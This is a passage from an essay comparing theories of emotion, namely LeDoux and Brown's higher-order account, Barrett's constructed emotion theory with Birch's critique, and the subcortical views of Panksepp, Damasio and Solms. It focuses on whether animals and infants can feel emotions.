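The premise does not by itself establish the conclusion. An event can affect a creature that has no idea of itself, as the lion affects the antelope. LeDoux and Brown would answer that the felt quality of fear includes the awareness that you yourself are in danger. This is plausible for the woman and the snake. But seeing already presents things from a point of view. She sees the snake as close, and it is close to her, although she need not appear in what she sees. If that is enough to make the danger hers, the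 self-schema seems to add detail to her fear rather than make it possible.

The theory also implies that there are no unconscious emotions, since an emotion just is a conscious experience, and that you can never be mistaken about which emotion you are feeling. LeDoux and Brown would have to say that the man who took a week to recognise his envy of a friend was not envious at the dinner, though he may be right that envy would have made sense of his behaviour. In *Book review*, a discussion of LeDoux's latest book, Lundh (2026) gives the simpler case of someone who says "I am not angry" in an angry voice. Most of us would think the speaker is angry. A defender of the theory could reply that the voice shows only that a survival circuit is active, but the speaker's friends would probably think that this misses something about the speaker's state of mind.

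### The thin "I" and Rolls's syntactic thoughts

Higher-order theorists often express the content of a higher-order state in a sentence such as "I am seeing red". The "I" marks the state as belonging to the creature that has it, but it need not involve any conscious idea of that creature. LeDoux and Brown prefer to drop the pronoun and say only that one is aware of the state. They require explicit self-awareness for emotions but not for seeing red, and this self-awareness depends on a self-schema built from autobiographical memory.

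Rosa (2018), in *The High-Order and Conscious Emotion*, describes LeDoux and Brown's model as requiring a self, but not a self that is conscious of itself. That is true of the theory of consciousness on which the model rests, but it doesn't fit what they say about emotion, where they call self-awareness a key part of the experience.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls holds that emotions are states brought about by rewards and punishers, and that a creature can be in such a state without feeling anything. A rat that works to avoid a shock has emotions in this sense. Rolls links feeling to what he calls higher-order syntactic thoughts, which are thoughts about one's own thoughts. They are syntactic because they combine symbols into structures such as "if this, then that", though the symbols need not be words of a natural language. Rolls thinks this ability evolved because it lets a creature correct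 a failed plan by working out which step was at fault. He suggests that it feels like something to be a creature that thinks about its own thoughts.

Rolls thus requires less for an emotion than LeDoux and Brown do. For a feeling, he requires symbolic thought but not a representation of one's own life story. It is puzzling, however, why the ability to correct a plan should make a burnt hand hurt. His explanation seems to fit conscious reasoning better than fear or pain.

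### Is self-reflection part of the definition?

In *The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary on a paper by Panksepp and colleagues, the psychologist Gregory Bonn (2017) objects that LeDoux and Brown have redefined emotion to require human-like self-reflection. On their definition, animals have defensive circuits but not fear, and the same reasoning seems to rule out emotion in small children and people with dementia who can't say what they felt a few minutes ago. Bonn adds that much human emotional experience is hard to describe, and asks whether it would also fail to qualify as emotion.

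Part of this is unfair, because LeDoux and Brown require only passive noticing, and they treat verbal report as a way to measure consciousness, not as consciousness itself. Brown has replied to critics that without a report we cannot be sure an experience was conscious. Bonn rightly answers that we cannot be sure it wasn't, either, but LeDoux agrees with him about this.

Bonn also finds the narrow definition ethically troubling. LeDoux (2019), in *The Tricky Problem with Other Minds*, cites the biologist Marian Dawkins for the opposite worry, that resting the case for treating animals well on their being conscious weakens it, because consciousness is so hard to establish. The moral consequences of a theory do not show whether it is true.

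The complaint about the definition is right on one point. LeDoux and Brown don't apply the word "emotion" to an animal that is conscious of danger but not of itself, and no experiment could show that this is wrong. Scarantino (2018) proposes instead that words like "fear" and "anger" should refer only to states that motivate action, whether or not any feeling comes with them. Rosa points out that if a threat can activate the amygdala without the person feeling fear, then amygdala activity is not enough for felt fear. But it doesn't follow that there are no unconscious emotions, or that subcortical circuits contribute only indirectly to conscious ones. Those claims come from the theory of consciousness, so anyone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept them.

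### Does the theory ask too much of infants?

Critics often say that higher-order theories overintellectualise consciousness. A newborn surely feels hunger, they say, but it has no thoughts about its mental states. Brown and colleagues reply that the requirements are lower than critics suppose. Some higher-order theorists hold that the necessary concepts are innate, others that they are quite simple, and others that the higher-order state needs no concepts at all. In one version, a brain mechanism monitors perception automatically, without the person's knowledge.

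This is a fair defence of higher-order theories of consciousness. It does much less to support LeDoux and Brown's account of emotion, which also requires a self-schema made of autobiographical memories and an emotion schema learned in childhood. A three-month-old baby has little of either. So on their theory the baby could be conscious, perhaps even of something unpleasant, without being afraid.

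How odd this seems depends on what the baby is supposed to lack. If it feels distress, then "fear" is perhaps just too specific a word for its state. Most people who say that a loud bang frightened a baby mean that the bang made it feel bad in a certain way, not that it knows what fear is. LeDoux and Brown have given no reason to think that the baby doesn't feel this way.

### Pre-reflective self-awareness

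Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study experience as it appears to the person having it, accept that a self is involved in every experience but deny that this requires representing oneself. Jean-Paul Sartre gives the example of counting cigarettes. While I count, I am absorbed in the cigarettes and have no thoughts about myself. Yet if someone asks what I am doing, I can answer at once that I am counting, without looking back to work out who was doing it. Sartre concludes that I was aware of my counting all along, though not as an object of thought.

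The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi uses this idea to argue against higher-order theories. He argues that every experience comes with a sense of being mine, which is there before I reflect on it. This sense could not come from a second mental state about the experience, because to recognise something as mine by inspecting it, as I might recognise my coat on a rack, I must already know what marks it as mine. Zahavi also doubts that an unconscious state could make another state conscious merely by being about it.

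A higher-order theorist can reply that the higher-order state is built to represent only the creature's own states. The thin "I" can therefore represent a state as the creature's own without first checking it for marks of ownership, as someone looking for their coat would check each coat. This seems a good answer to the coat argument, but it doesn't remove the other doubt, which first-order theorists share and which applies to higher-order theories in general.

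The choice between the thin "I" and Sartre's pre-reflective awareness hardly matters for emotion, because either would allow a creature to feel a pain as its own without knowing anything about its past. If that is enough for pain, LeDoux and Brown need a reason to treat fear differently. Their reason was that fear concerns what affects oneself, but so does pain.

### How LeDoux's position has moved

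LeDoux himself now allows for something very like pre-reflective self-awareness. Tulving's scheme has a third form of consciousness, which he called anoetic. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* defines it as implicit awareness of oneself and the world in the moment. LeDoux's 2022 article places it at the edge of consciousness, where it usually goes unnoticed beneath thoughts and perceptions. It is not completely unconscious, because people can notice it by attending to it. It includes awareness of the state of one's own body, and it lets people know that their mental and bodily states are theirs without having to affirm it.

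In his 2019 book, from which *The Tricky Problem with Other Minds* comes, LeDoux linked the sense that "this thought or feeling is mine" to autonoetic consciousness and to features of the prefrontal cortex that only humans have. By 2022 he had changed his view considerably, and attributed a tacit version of that sense to anoetic consciousness, which he thinks other mammals may share.

His 2023 book, *The Four Realms of Existence*, places human beings in four layered realms, the biological, the neurobiological, the cognitive and the conscious. Much of the thinking that guides behaviour belongs to the cognitive realm and can go on unconsciously. According to Lundh, LeDoux speculates there about which animals have each form of consciousness:

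| Form | What one is aware of | Memory it depends on | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anoetic | Oneself and the world, tacitly and in the moment | Procedural memory, as in skills and habits | All mammals |
| Noetic | Facts and concepts | Semantic memory | Monkeys, apes and humans |
| Autonoetic | Oneself as having a past and a future | Episodic memory | Humans and possibly some other great apes |

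LeDoux bases these guesses largely on anatomy. Other primates have a lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, though it is less developed than ours. Other mammals lack it and have mainly the areas on the inner side. His conclusions about rats have varied. In 2022 he suggested that the inner areas, working with the hippocampus, might give mammals a wordless noetic awareness of what things mean for their survival. He calls all of this highly speculative, and accepts that memory tests on animals can reveal the groundwork of a form of consciousness but not the consciousness itself. Anatomy is also an uncertain guide to ability, since, as Rosa notes, crows and grey parrots reason and plan without a cerebral cortex like that of mammals.

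Anoetic consciousness also raises a problem for the rest of the theory. Lundh quotes LeDoux as saying that anoetic states make noetic and autonoetic states feel like something. If so, the felt part of the woman's fear comes from a form of consciousness that rats may share, and her knowledge of snakes and of herself determines only what the feeling is about. LeDoux tries to fit anoetic states into a higher-order theory by treating them as a tacit monitoring of lower states. But Brown and colleagues suggested in 2019 that some animals may be aware of their bodies without any higher-order representation. It is hard to see how such awareness could exist if a state is conscious only when the creature represents being in it.

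LeDoux and Brown's 2017 paper left open whether emotion can exist without language, but LeDoux has since become stricter. In *The Four Realms* he writes that people can feel emotionally aroused without emotion words, but can't feel a particular emotion without the word for it. Lundh asks whether we also can't feel hungry, tired or in pain without the words, and notes that LeDoux describes vague feelings of discomfort that turn into fear as a situation unfolds. This implies that people feel something before they label it.

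In March LeDoux told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, for *From an Outsider to a Champion for the Cognitive Neuroscience of Emotion* (2026), that the emotion is the conscious feeling and that defensive responses are not emotional at all. But in June he told the journalist John Horgan (2026), in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, that while writing *The Four Realms* he had begun to see the self as "an unnecessary construct". He now thinks that the phenomena people group under "the self" would be better described in terms of the four realms, and that memory gives us a sense of continuity by building stories about what we do. This need not contradict the 2017 slogan, since the self there was already just a set of memories. However, if the self is a story built from memory, an animal without that story lacks a narrative of its fear, and it does not follow that the animal lacks the fear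 itself.

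## The view that emotions are built from learned concepts

In LeDoux's account, the snake starts two processes in the woman's brain, one that stops her mid-step and another that ends in her feeling afraid. In Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the feeling also depends on what a person has learned, but there is only one process. The brain uses past experience to prepare the body for what is about to happen, and the feeling of fear arises from that preparation. To feel afraid, the woman needs a concept of fear, but she need not represent herself as the one who is afraid.

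### Predicting the body

The theory starts from the brain's basic job, which, according to Barrett and Lida in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, is to run the body without wasting energy by anticipating what it will need. If the brain raised blood pressure only after it had dropped, a person would faint whenever she stood up. Physiologists call this anticipatory regulation allostasis. Interoception is the brain's sensing of the heart, lungs, gut and other organs.

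The signals that reach the brain are ambiguous. A tight chest may come from exertion, an infection or bad news. Barrett and Lida think the brain resolves this ambiguity by reassembling parts of past episodes that resemble the present one, which serve as predictions of what to do next and what sensations will follow. Incoming signals select the prediction that fits best, and if none fits well, the brain can learn from the mismatch. Barrett calls the group of past episodes brought together in this way a concept. The brain assembles it afresh each time around some purpose, so a dandelion is food to someone making a salad and a weed to someone tidying a flower bed.

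Suppose the woman's heart pounds equally hard on three evenings. On the first, she hears the growl on her way home. Her brain draws on earlier episodes, perhaps of being chased by a dog and followed at night, and readies her legs for running. The pounding is part of this preparation, and she feels fear. On the second, she is behind a curtain, about to sing with her band. Her brain draws on earlier concerts and prepares her to step out, and she feels excited. On the third, she is at home on the sofa, where nothing calls for a fast heartbeat. The signals from her chest don't match what her brain predicted, her legs ache, and the episodes that fit best are past bouts of flu. She feels ill and goes to bed.

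On this theory, the concept shapes her experience from the start, rather than naming a pounding heart she has already felt. It also shapes what she does. With a different past, she might have felt her pounding heart on the second evening as dread. A thermometer could show that she was wrong about the flu, but Barrett recognises no comparable instrument for telling fear from excitement.

Barrett accepts that LeDoux's survival circuits exist. *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors* (Barrett and Finlay, 2018) treats them as one ingredient of human emotion and holds that the brain must still give meaning to the actions they support. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, arguing from Rolls's theory, objects that Barrett's heavy emphasis on interoception fits badly with the evidence against James's theory. This seems to do less damage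 to Barrett's view than to James's, because Barrett agrees that the state of the body does not settle which emotion a person has.

### Concepts without words, valence without concepts

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *Emotionless Animals?*, points out that in her recent work Barrett denies any necessary link between emotion concepts and language. On her view, words help people acquire the concepts but are not required. Adults teach a child what money is by using one word for a coin, a banknote, a plastic card and a number on a screen, and without the word the child would struggle to see what these have in common. Barrett thinks children learn "fear" in much the same way. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) describes an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but none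 in the United States. Supplying names as feedback did not help them. These adults already had a language and many emotion concepts, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about how children first learn such concepts.

The theory requires concepts only for emotions, so a creature without concepts could still feel good or bad. Birch thinks we find this hard to imagine because, when we try to picture feeling bad without any concept, we end up applying the concept of feeling bad. He compares this to our inability to imagine a bat's echolocation, which is no reason to think that bats experience nothing.

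A change in the theory makes this less secure than it sounds. In the version Barrett proposed in 2006, affect came first, and the mind turned it into emotions by categorising it. Barrett and Lida now say that valence is an abstract feature, which the brain computes while making sense of its signals. Like threat and reward, they say, it is a highly compressed summary of many detailed signals. If a rat's brain is too simple to compute threat, it may be too simple to compute valence as well. Birch mentions that the philosopher Marco Viola has raised a similar doubt, but does not pursue it. Barrett could reply that valence is a cruder summary than threat, since it only needs to register how well the body is being regulated. That is plausible, but it is a further hypothesis about animal brains.

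### Why animals would lack emotions

Birch argues that emotion concepts, as Barrett understands them, lack the sensory basis that some other concepts have. A creature can group red things together without words because they trigger certain receptors in the eye. Fear is more varied. A man might flee from a bear, hesitate before walking on to a comedy stage, freeze at an email about his job application, or keep refreshing the news of a disaster that may involve a friend. These situations look and sound nothing alike, and his behaviour in them has little in common. They all count as fear because each involves a perceived threat to which people normally respond with vigilance or escape. "Normally" here refers to a community's expectations about how its members should respond. To acquire the concept, a creature must therefore notice a very abstract likeness and live in a group with social norms.

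Barrett accepts this implication. In the Irish Examiner article *Do animals have emotions or are we merely projecting our own?*, she says that chimpanzees can categorise abstractly but that, as far as anyone knows, only human brains can manage abstractions of this magnitude. Some constructionists are more hopeful about animals. Eliza Bliss-Moreau, who works with Barrett, has suggested looking at macaques and birds of the crow family. Bees can also learn to respond to whether two things are the same or different. Birch replies that recognising sameness is not enough without norms, which he doubts even the great apes have in the relevant sense. At best, this approach would attribute emotions to a few clever species. Birch also finds it implausible that whether animals have emotions should depend on such matters, though he concedes that our intuitions about pets are weak evidence.

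Barrett softens the conclusion by making emotion relative to an observer. In her view, an animal's fear is "real for human observers but not necessarily for the creature itself". The idea goes back to her *Emotions Are Real* and fits her claim that fear is real in the way money is.

Birch imagines a camera that films a mouse startling in a laboratory. Years later a scientist watches the film and judges that the mouse was afraid. On Barrett's view, this judgement makes it true that the mouse was afraid from the scientist's perspective, which would not have been true if nobody had watched the film. But the judgement doesn't change what the mouse experienced or decided. The comparison with money fails for the same reason. We can say that a banknote has value only for us because the note has no perspective of its own, but people who wonder whether mice feel fear are asking what the mouse itself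 feels. Birch concludes that it is simpler to say that the mouse either feels fear or doesn't, depending on its own concepts. If it lacks the right ones, Barrett's theory implies that it has no emotions.

### A version modelled on smell

Birch thinks the theory can keep most of its attractions without this result. He distinguishes Barrett's abstract version from a grounded one, in which emotion concepts pick out real similarities in the signals that an animal receives from its own brain and body. He models the grounded version on smell. Nobody believes that all smells are mixtures of five or seven basic ones, and trained perfumers and wine tasters have richer experiences than novices because they have finer concepts. Yet citrus smells have something in common beyond a conventional label, though chemists find it hard to say what, since similar molecules can smell quite different and dissimilar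 ones can smell alike. Citrus smells may be alike because each comes from one of several blends of molecules, with no single molecule present in all the blends.

On the grounded version, an animal recognises fear much as it recognises a smell. Instances of fear share patterns of activity below the cortex, perhaps in different circuits in different cases, and the animal detects the similarity from the inside. The view is still constructionist, because there are many such patterns, a creature has concepts for only some of them, and the concepts it has affect how it feels. A rat could have emotion concepts without having any norms, just as it can recognise smells without them. But its concepts might differ from ours. A dog may have a concept of lavender only if lavender matters to dogs, and the way it sorts its inner states may likewise not match our categories of "fear" and "anger".

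The contrast between the two versions is less sharp than Birch's terms suggest. Barrett and Lida use smell as an example of an abstract category, because different chemicals can have the same effect on the nose. So a dog could have a category that is abstract in Barrett's sense. Birch and Barrett disagree about whether the instances of fear have anything in common inside the animal before anyone groups them. The example of smell makes it easier to believe that they do, but we know that receptors in the nose respond to molecules, and we can test which molecules affect which receptors. Nobody has found comparable detectors for patterns of fear, and Birch says we should not expect to find the patterns easily from outside. If the list of alternative patterns can be extended without limit, it will be hard to show that the grounded version is wrong.

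### Variation

Barrett's main evidence against a common core is the variety of emotional episodes. She argues against basic emotion theory, a family of views on which a small set of emotions, usually including happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust, evolved to deal with recurring problems. In most versions, each emotion has its own typical expression and physiology. Panksepp's theory, with its seven inherited systems, belongs to this family.

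Researchers have long looked for a bodily "fingerprint" of each emotion. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* reports that brain scans, facial coding and physiological measures have not revealed one, though it cites a contrary study. According to van Heijst and colleagues, anger as a whole has no specific pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating, but narrower kinds do, such as anger that makes a person withdraw and anger in self-defence. This finding fits two explanations. A basic emotion theorist can say that "anger" was too broad a label, while Barrett would say that the patterns reflect the different demands that withdrawing and fighting make on the body.

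The evidence from brain imaging is similarly disputed. Researchers sympathetic to Barrett pooled earlier studies and found no single region specific to fear, disgust, anger or sadness. Other analyses have found distinguishable, overlapping patterns of activity for different emotions. Barrett and Lida object that such a pattern is a statistical summary that need not appear in anybody's brain, just as no family contains 2.53 people even though that was the average size of an American household in 2020. But averages can still be used to distinguish two groups, so the comparison does not show that the patterns are uninformative. Barrett and Lida also report that the patterns for a given emotion vary substantially from one study to another, which is more worrying for basic emotion theory.

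Animals' responses to threat vary too. A rat that is free to move avoids a place that may be dangerous, while a confined rat freezes. If the threat is certain and there is no escape, the rat may kick bedding at it or leap on it and bite. Rats also use different circuits to defend themselves against a cat and against a dominant rat. This variation counts against identifying fear with one circuit and one response, but not against Adolphs's view, which identifies a fear state by its role in coordinating whatever response the situation calls for. On his view, a rat should behave differently when it can't escape.

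Barrett and Finlay describe an even simpler case. A zebrafish larva, about five millimetres long, can flip away from a predator in under 24 milliseconds. If it has about 50 milliseconds more, its escape becomes harder to predict, and with up to 200 it can take nearby hiding places into account. They argue from this that even reflexes are flexible, purposeful actions. However, the larva has almost no experience to draw on, so its flexibility suggests that varied and well-judged defence can exist without learned concepts.

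Some of the evidence concerns how people read emotions in others. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett shows a close-up of a woman's face that readers interpret differently once they learn that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. The example shows how much observers rely on context, but Williams felt triumphant whether or not they could tell from her face.

### Emotional granularity

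Perhaps the most persuasive evidence is that people differ in how finely they distinguish their feelings, which Barrett calls emotional granularity. According to Inverse's *Everything You Thought You Knew About Feelings Is Wrong*, she became interested in this as a graduate student, when she spent three years failing to replicate findings about self-esteem and depression and noticed that many people could not tell whether they were anxious or depressed. Someone with low granularity may know only that she feels bad and tired, while people Barrett calls "sommeliers of emotion" easily tell feeling weary from feeling jaded. Barrett holds that their skill changes the feelings themselves, as a sommelier's training changes the taste of the wine.

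Birch points out that a basic emotion theorist can explain granularity differently. If most feelings are blends of a few basic emotions, people may differ in how well they pick out the components, as they do with the ingredients of a soup. The novice and the expert would then have much the same feeling, but the expert would notice more in it. Differences in what people say about their feelings can't show by themselves whether learning a finer concept changes the feeling or only the report of it. A more direct test is whether people who lose the meanings of emotion words through brain disease also lose the emotions.

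Comparisons between cultures don't settle the matter either, because both sides can explain the findings. Some languages have emotion words with no English equivalent, such as the Danish *hygge*, the cosiness of eating and drinking with friends. Yet researchers who compared more than two thousand languages found enough similarity to translate "anger" and "fear" across them. Basic emotion theorists can treat the unfamiliar emotions as blends of basic ones. Constructionists can say that the familiar ones are widespread because people everywhere face threats and find it useful to have a concept for their response.

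Birch calls this a deadlock and says that Barrett's theory does not yet have compelling evidence in its favour. Barrett and Lida reasonably ask how far basic emotion theory can be stretched before it fails. But they also say that the existing findings, including those that support the rival view, are consistent with their own theory, which predicts most of them. This raises the question of what result would count against their theory.

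### The 2025 exchange

Van Heijst and colleagues thought that both theories might be right about different things. They sorted the research by the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour: how it works, how it develops, what it is good for, and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theory is mostly about how emotions evolved, and Barrett's theory mostly about how they work. They proposed that basic emotion theory explains emotions, meaning bodily responses that promote survival, while Barrett's theory explains feelings, meaning the mind's representation of those bodily changes.

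This would allow rats to have emotions while leaving open what they feel. The definitions are odd on this point, though, because van Heijst and colleagues say that feelings can arguably be studied only in humans but also class affect as a feeling that animals can have. They recognise that showing that an animal feels affect may be as hard as showing that it feels fear.

Barrett and colleagues rejected the proposal in 2025, writing that it rested on three misleading simplifications. They called the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable" because the theories start from incompatible assumptions and call for different methods. The example of the racing heart shows why Barrett could not accept the division. On her theory, the woman's brain makes predictions from past episodes, and these help to make her heart race, so the same concept shapes both the bodily change and the feeling. Her body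 does not first enter a state of fear that her mind then represents.

This is a good reason to reject the division as an account of Barrett's theory, but it doesn't rule out a compromise. Birch's grounded version keeps the role of concepts and accepts shared circuits below the cortex. He notes that Scarantino has moved toward the same compromise from the opposite side, by allowing that a basic emotion may involve different brain mechanisms on different occasions.

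### Is it only a theory of concepts?

Adolphs objects that the theory is really about emotion concepts. The patient S.M., who could explain fear but seemed not to feel it, provides some support for this objection. If someone can have the concept without the state, then explaining how people acquire and apply the concept seems to leave out the state. Barrett (2017) replied to an earlier paper by Adolphs by placing his theory in an old tradition that divides the mind into innate faculties, each producing its own kind of state. This explains the origin of his view but doesn't answer the objection.

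A better answer is that Barrett and Adolphs mean different things by "concept". S.M. can put her knowledge of fear into words, but a concept in Barrett's sense is a set of predictions that adjusts the heart and muscles and prepares an action. A language model that can define fear has no body to regulate, so it has no concept of fear in this sense. S.M. may lack one too, or have one that works badly. If so, Barrett's theory does concern emotion states, and the case of S.M. doesn't refute it.

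But this answer makes it harder to deny emotions to animals. Barrett and Lida say that all animals, and even bacteria, form categories in order to act. A rat's brain presumably also prepares its body on the basis of past encounters. The rat doesn't grasp the abstract likeness between freezing at the scent of a cat and dreading an email. Yet it is unclear why the woman needs to grasp that likeness when she hears the growl, since on Barrett's account her brain assembles a concept from episodes that resemble the current one. When asked what makes the varied instances of fear all count as fear, Barrett and Lida reply that the question is not meaningful from a constructionist perspective.

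Barrett could still say that even a single episode of fear must be organised around a goal, such as protecting oneself from a threat, and that a rat's brain may be unable to represent one. Barrett and Lida suggest this about flies and rats. But Barrett and Finlay describe a newly hatched fish's escape as purposeful, so Barrett needs to explain what a goal of self-protection adds to a purposeful escape, and why fear should require it.

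## The view that emotional feelings arise below the cortex

Jaak Panksepp thinks a rat can feel fear without a goal of self-protection, a concept of fear, or a higher part of its brain registering what the lower parts are doing. He thinks the circuits that organise the rat's escape also make it feel afraid, and that all mammals inherit much the same circuits. The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms also place the source of feeling below the cortex, but they disagree with Panksepp about what a feeling is. Damasio thinks it comes from sensing the condition of the body, and Solms thinks it reflects how far the body has strayed from what it needs.

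### Feeling, learning and thought

In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp divides emotional life into three levels. Raw feeling, which he calls primary-process affect, comes from inherited circuits near the brain's midline, in the midbrain and the regions just above it. Learning, the secondary process, attaches these feelings to new sights, places and times. Thought, the tertiary process, lets a creature dwell on a feeling, plan around it and be aware of having it.

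Raw feeling steers what a young animal learns and, later, what it can think about. As the cortex matures, thought begins to regulate feeling, so a man may calm himself after an insult, or stay angry for a week because he keeps going over it. But Panksepp denies that the cortex can produce any feeling on its own. Jealousy and shame may only be mixtures of older feelings with memories and ideas, though he admits that nobody knows whether thought adds something new.

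Panksepp uses Tulving's word "anoetic", meaning experience without knowledge, to describe raw feeling, including some of the most intense experiences a creature can have. LeDoux uses the same word for a faint background awareness at the edge of consciousness.

### The seven systems

Panksepp identified seven inherited systems and wrote their names in capitals. The ordinary word "fear" covers raw feeling, learning and thought together, and he wanted to avoid ascribing to one circuit what belongs to the whole animal. White (2026), in *Affect before diagnosis*, a defence of the theory written for psychiatrists, explains what each system does:

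| System | Pleasant or unpleasant | What it moves a mammal to do |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Pleasant | Explore, forage and pursue goals |
| LUST | Pleasant | Mate, despite the costs and risks |
| CARE | Pleasant | Look after its young |
| PLAY | Pleasant | Romp with others, especially when young |
| FEAR | Unpleasant | Escape from threats or avoid them |
| RAGE | Unpleasant | Attack whatever blocks its way, and defend what it has |
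| PANIC/GRIEF | Unpleasant | Regain contact with companions after a separation |

In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, a reply to Barrett, Panksepp explains that only a few things set off the FEAR system in an inexperienced rat. The smell of a cat, pain and sudden noises do, but the sight of a cat does not until a cat has threatened the rat. Psychologists call this change fear conditioning, and many of them describe it without mentioning feeling. Panksepp thinks that feeling drives the learning, because the rat's terror links whatever the rat sees and hears at the time to the FEAR system.

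In Panksepp's view, the woman's raw feeling comes from the same FEAR system whether the trigger is a sound, a place or a thought. The growl that stops her on her way home is a sudden noise, and it acts on this system much as it would on a rat's. The next evening her heart speeds up at the same corner because she has learned to associate the place with the feeling. Later, in bed, she imagines being bitten and plans another route. Her thoughts can now rouse the system without a dog nearby.

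Because the inherited systems start with so few triggers, Panksepp thinks constructionists still have plenty to explain, and that his theory and Barrett's can both be true. He accepts that people construct much of their emotional life, as long as they construct it from inherited feelings. Barrett would accept only pleasant and unpleasant feeling as raw material, so they disagree about whether there are seven kinds of inherited feeling or closer to two.

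The evidence that animals have good and bad feelings is better than the evidence that they have several distinct emotions. Panksepp relies heavily on the fact that animals work to switch some of these circuits on and others off, and return to or avoid places where an experimenter has stimulated them. He acknowledges that this shows whether a state is good or bad for the animal, but not exactly what the animal feels. Rats also give long calls at about 22 kilohertz in unpleasant situations and short chirps at about 50 kilohertz in pleasant ones, but this too separates only bad from good. Panksepp replies that animals can tell some of the pleasant states apart and that drugs affect the systems differently. The drug effects show that the systems differ chemically, which is some reason to expect different feelings but doesn't establish them.

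Panksepp distinguishes the seven systems from bodily feelings such as hunger and sensory feelings such as the pleasure of a sweet taste. The physiologist Derek Denton instead classed thirst, hunger for air, pain and the craving for salt as "primordial emotions", because each takes over a creature's attention and compels it to act. He thought consciousness began with these emotions. If he was right, the earliest feelings concerned air and water rather than predators or mates.

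### Damasio: feeling the state of the body

Damasio's account is closer to Denton's. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (Damasio and Damasio, 2024) starts with bacteria, which detect chemicals and respond to them intelligently but cannot represent their own condition. A nervous system makes such representation possible. The Damasios think the first conscious states were homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being, through which a creature discovers that it exists and how well it is doing. (Homeostasis keeps conditions inside the body within the limits that life requires.) When a creature can also see and hear, its feelings and its images of the world combine to give it a point of view.

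According to the review *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, Damasio thinks that emotional feelings such as fear and joy came later than these "primordial" ones. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, describe emotional feelings as patterns of change in the body's condition. When an animal meets a predator, its heart beats faster and its body uses more energy, and sensing these changes contributes to its fear. But Panksepp thinks that raw fear comes from the brain systems that prepare the escape, and he blames William James for the idea that feelings are reports from the body. Damasio has moved some way towards Panksepp's view. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, credits him with moving the source of feeling down to the brainstem and including the brain's own instinctual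 systems among the things it registers.

Singer and Damasio also propose a mechanism. Most nerve fibres that serve sight, movement and reasoning have a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulation that makes their signals fast and precise. Most fibres that carry signals from the organs have little or none. In mammals, about 80 per cent of the fibres in the vagus nerve, the main nerve between the brainstem and the organs, lack myelin. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore alter a signal along its way. In a few parts of the brain, hormones and toxins also pass freely from the blood to the nerve cells. Singer and Damasio say that body and nervous system "comingle" here, so the brain's representation of the body consists partly of the body itself.

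This may explain why hunger seems to be inside us and a tree outside us, but it doesn't explain why the mixture feels like anything. Singer and Damasio argue that a feeling could not guide behaviour unless the creature were conscious of it, but bacteria guide their behaviour without feeling. Signals about blood pressure also reach the brainstem from inside the body, and we normally don't feel them.

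### Solms: feeling what the body needs

On Solms's account, a creature feels a need when it can't rely on its automatic responses to meet that need and has to choose what to do. He doesn't think that thermostats are conscious, or that every living thing is. He gives blood pressure as an example of regulation that happens entirely without consciousness.

We breathe for hours without noticing because the reflex works. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal caught in a burning building, where breathing as usual no longer brings in enough oxygen. The animal has no instinct for this situation, but if it feels suffocation grow worse in one direction and ease in another, it can change course in time.

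Feelings also have to distinguish between needs, since an animal cannot make up for a lack of air by cooling down. If overheating and suffocation counted towards a single total, the animal in the building might lower the total by avoiding the flames, and suffocate. Solms and his colleagues suggest that this is why needs feel different in kind. Needs also have to be dealt with in turn. A lecturer whose bladder is filling may notice it only when the lecture ends and they can do something about it, unless the need becomes so urgent that it intrudes.

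Solms states the theory in terms of free energy, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses as a measure of how badly a creature's sensations fit its predictions. For a single signal, the formula is:

F = ½(ωe² − log ω)

Here e is the prediction error, the gap between the predicted and the actual signal, and ω is precision, or how much confidence the brain places in the signal. If e is 2 and ω is 1, F is 2. If the creature then acts and cuts the error to 1, F falls to 0.5. If it instead leaves the error at 2 and lowers ω to 0.25, F falls only to about 1.2. The creature cannot get rid of the problem by ignoring all its signals, because −log ω grows without limit as ω approaches zero.

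A creature can thus reduce F by acting, by revising its prediction, or by adjusting its confidence. Solms links revising predictions to perception and adjusting confidence to feeling. In his view, rising uncertainty about a need feels bad and falling uncertainty feels good. He associates adjusting confidence with the brainstem's arousal system, and thinks the PAG registers the errors that remain after each round of action.

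A toothache that has stayed exactly the same for a month still hurts, though nothing about it is uncertain, so it seems to be a counterexample. Solms can answer that evolution fixes a creature's most basic expectations, so the body never learns to expect a damaged tooth and the prediction error remains. This is reasonable, but it makes the pain depend on how far the body's condition is from the condition it needs, and uncertainty then explains less of the pain.

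Solms's theory also differs from Panksepp's on fear. Solms regards freezing and fleeing as inherited predictions about what will keep an animal safe. He argues that the animal feels fear because these predictions don't cover every case, and that the feeling fades as a successful response becomes automatic. A rat that had fled down the same tunnel a hundred times might feel very little. On Panksepp's account, it would feel afraid as long as the FEAR system was active, however routine the escape.

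### A self that doesn't reflect

LeDoux and Brown say there is no emotion without a self. Panksepp could agree, because he thinks there is a self in the brainstem. Alcaro, Carta and Panksepp (2017), in the paper that Bonn's commentary defends, point out that psychologists usually treat the self as an object, something a person perceives by attending to it. They propose an older self, the affective core, that depends on structures beneath the cortex. As Bonn explains the idea, raw emotions are urges towards or away from things. A creature that has one already stands in some relation to the world, and this gives it a basic sense of being a subject before it has any thoughts about itself.

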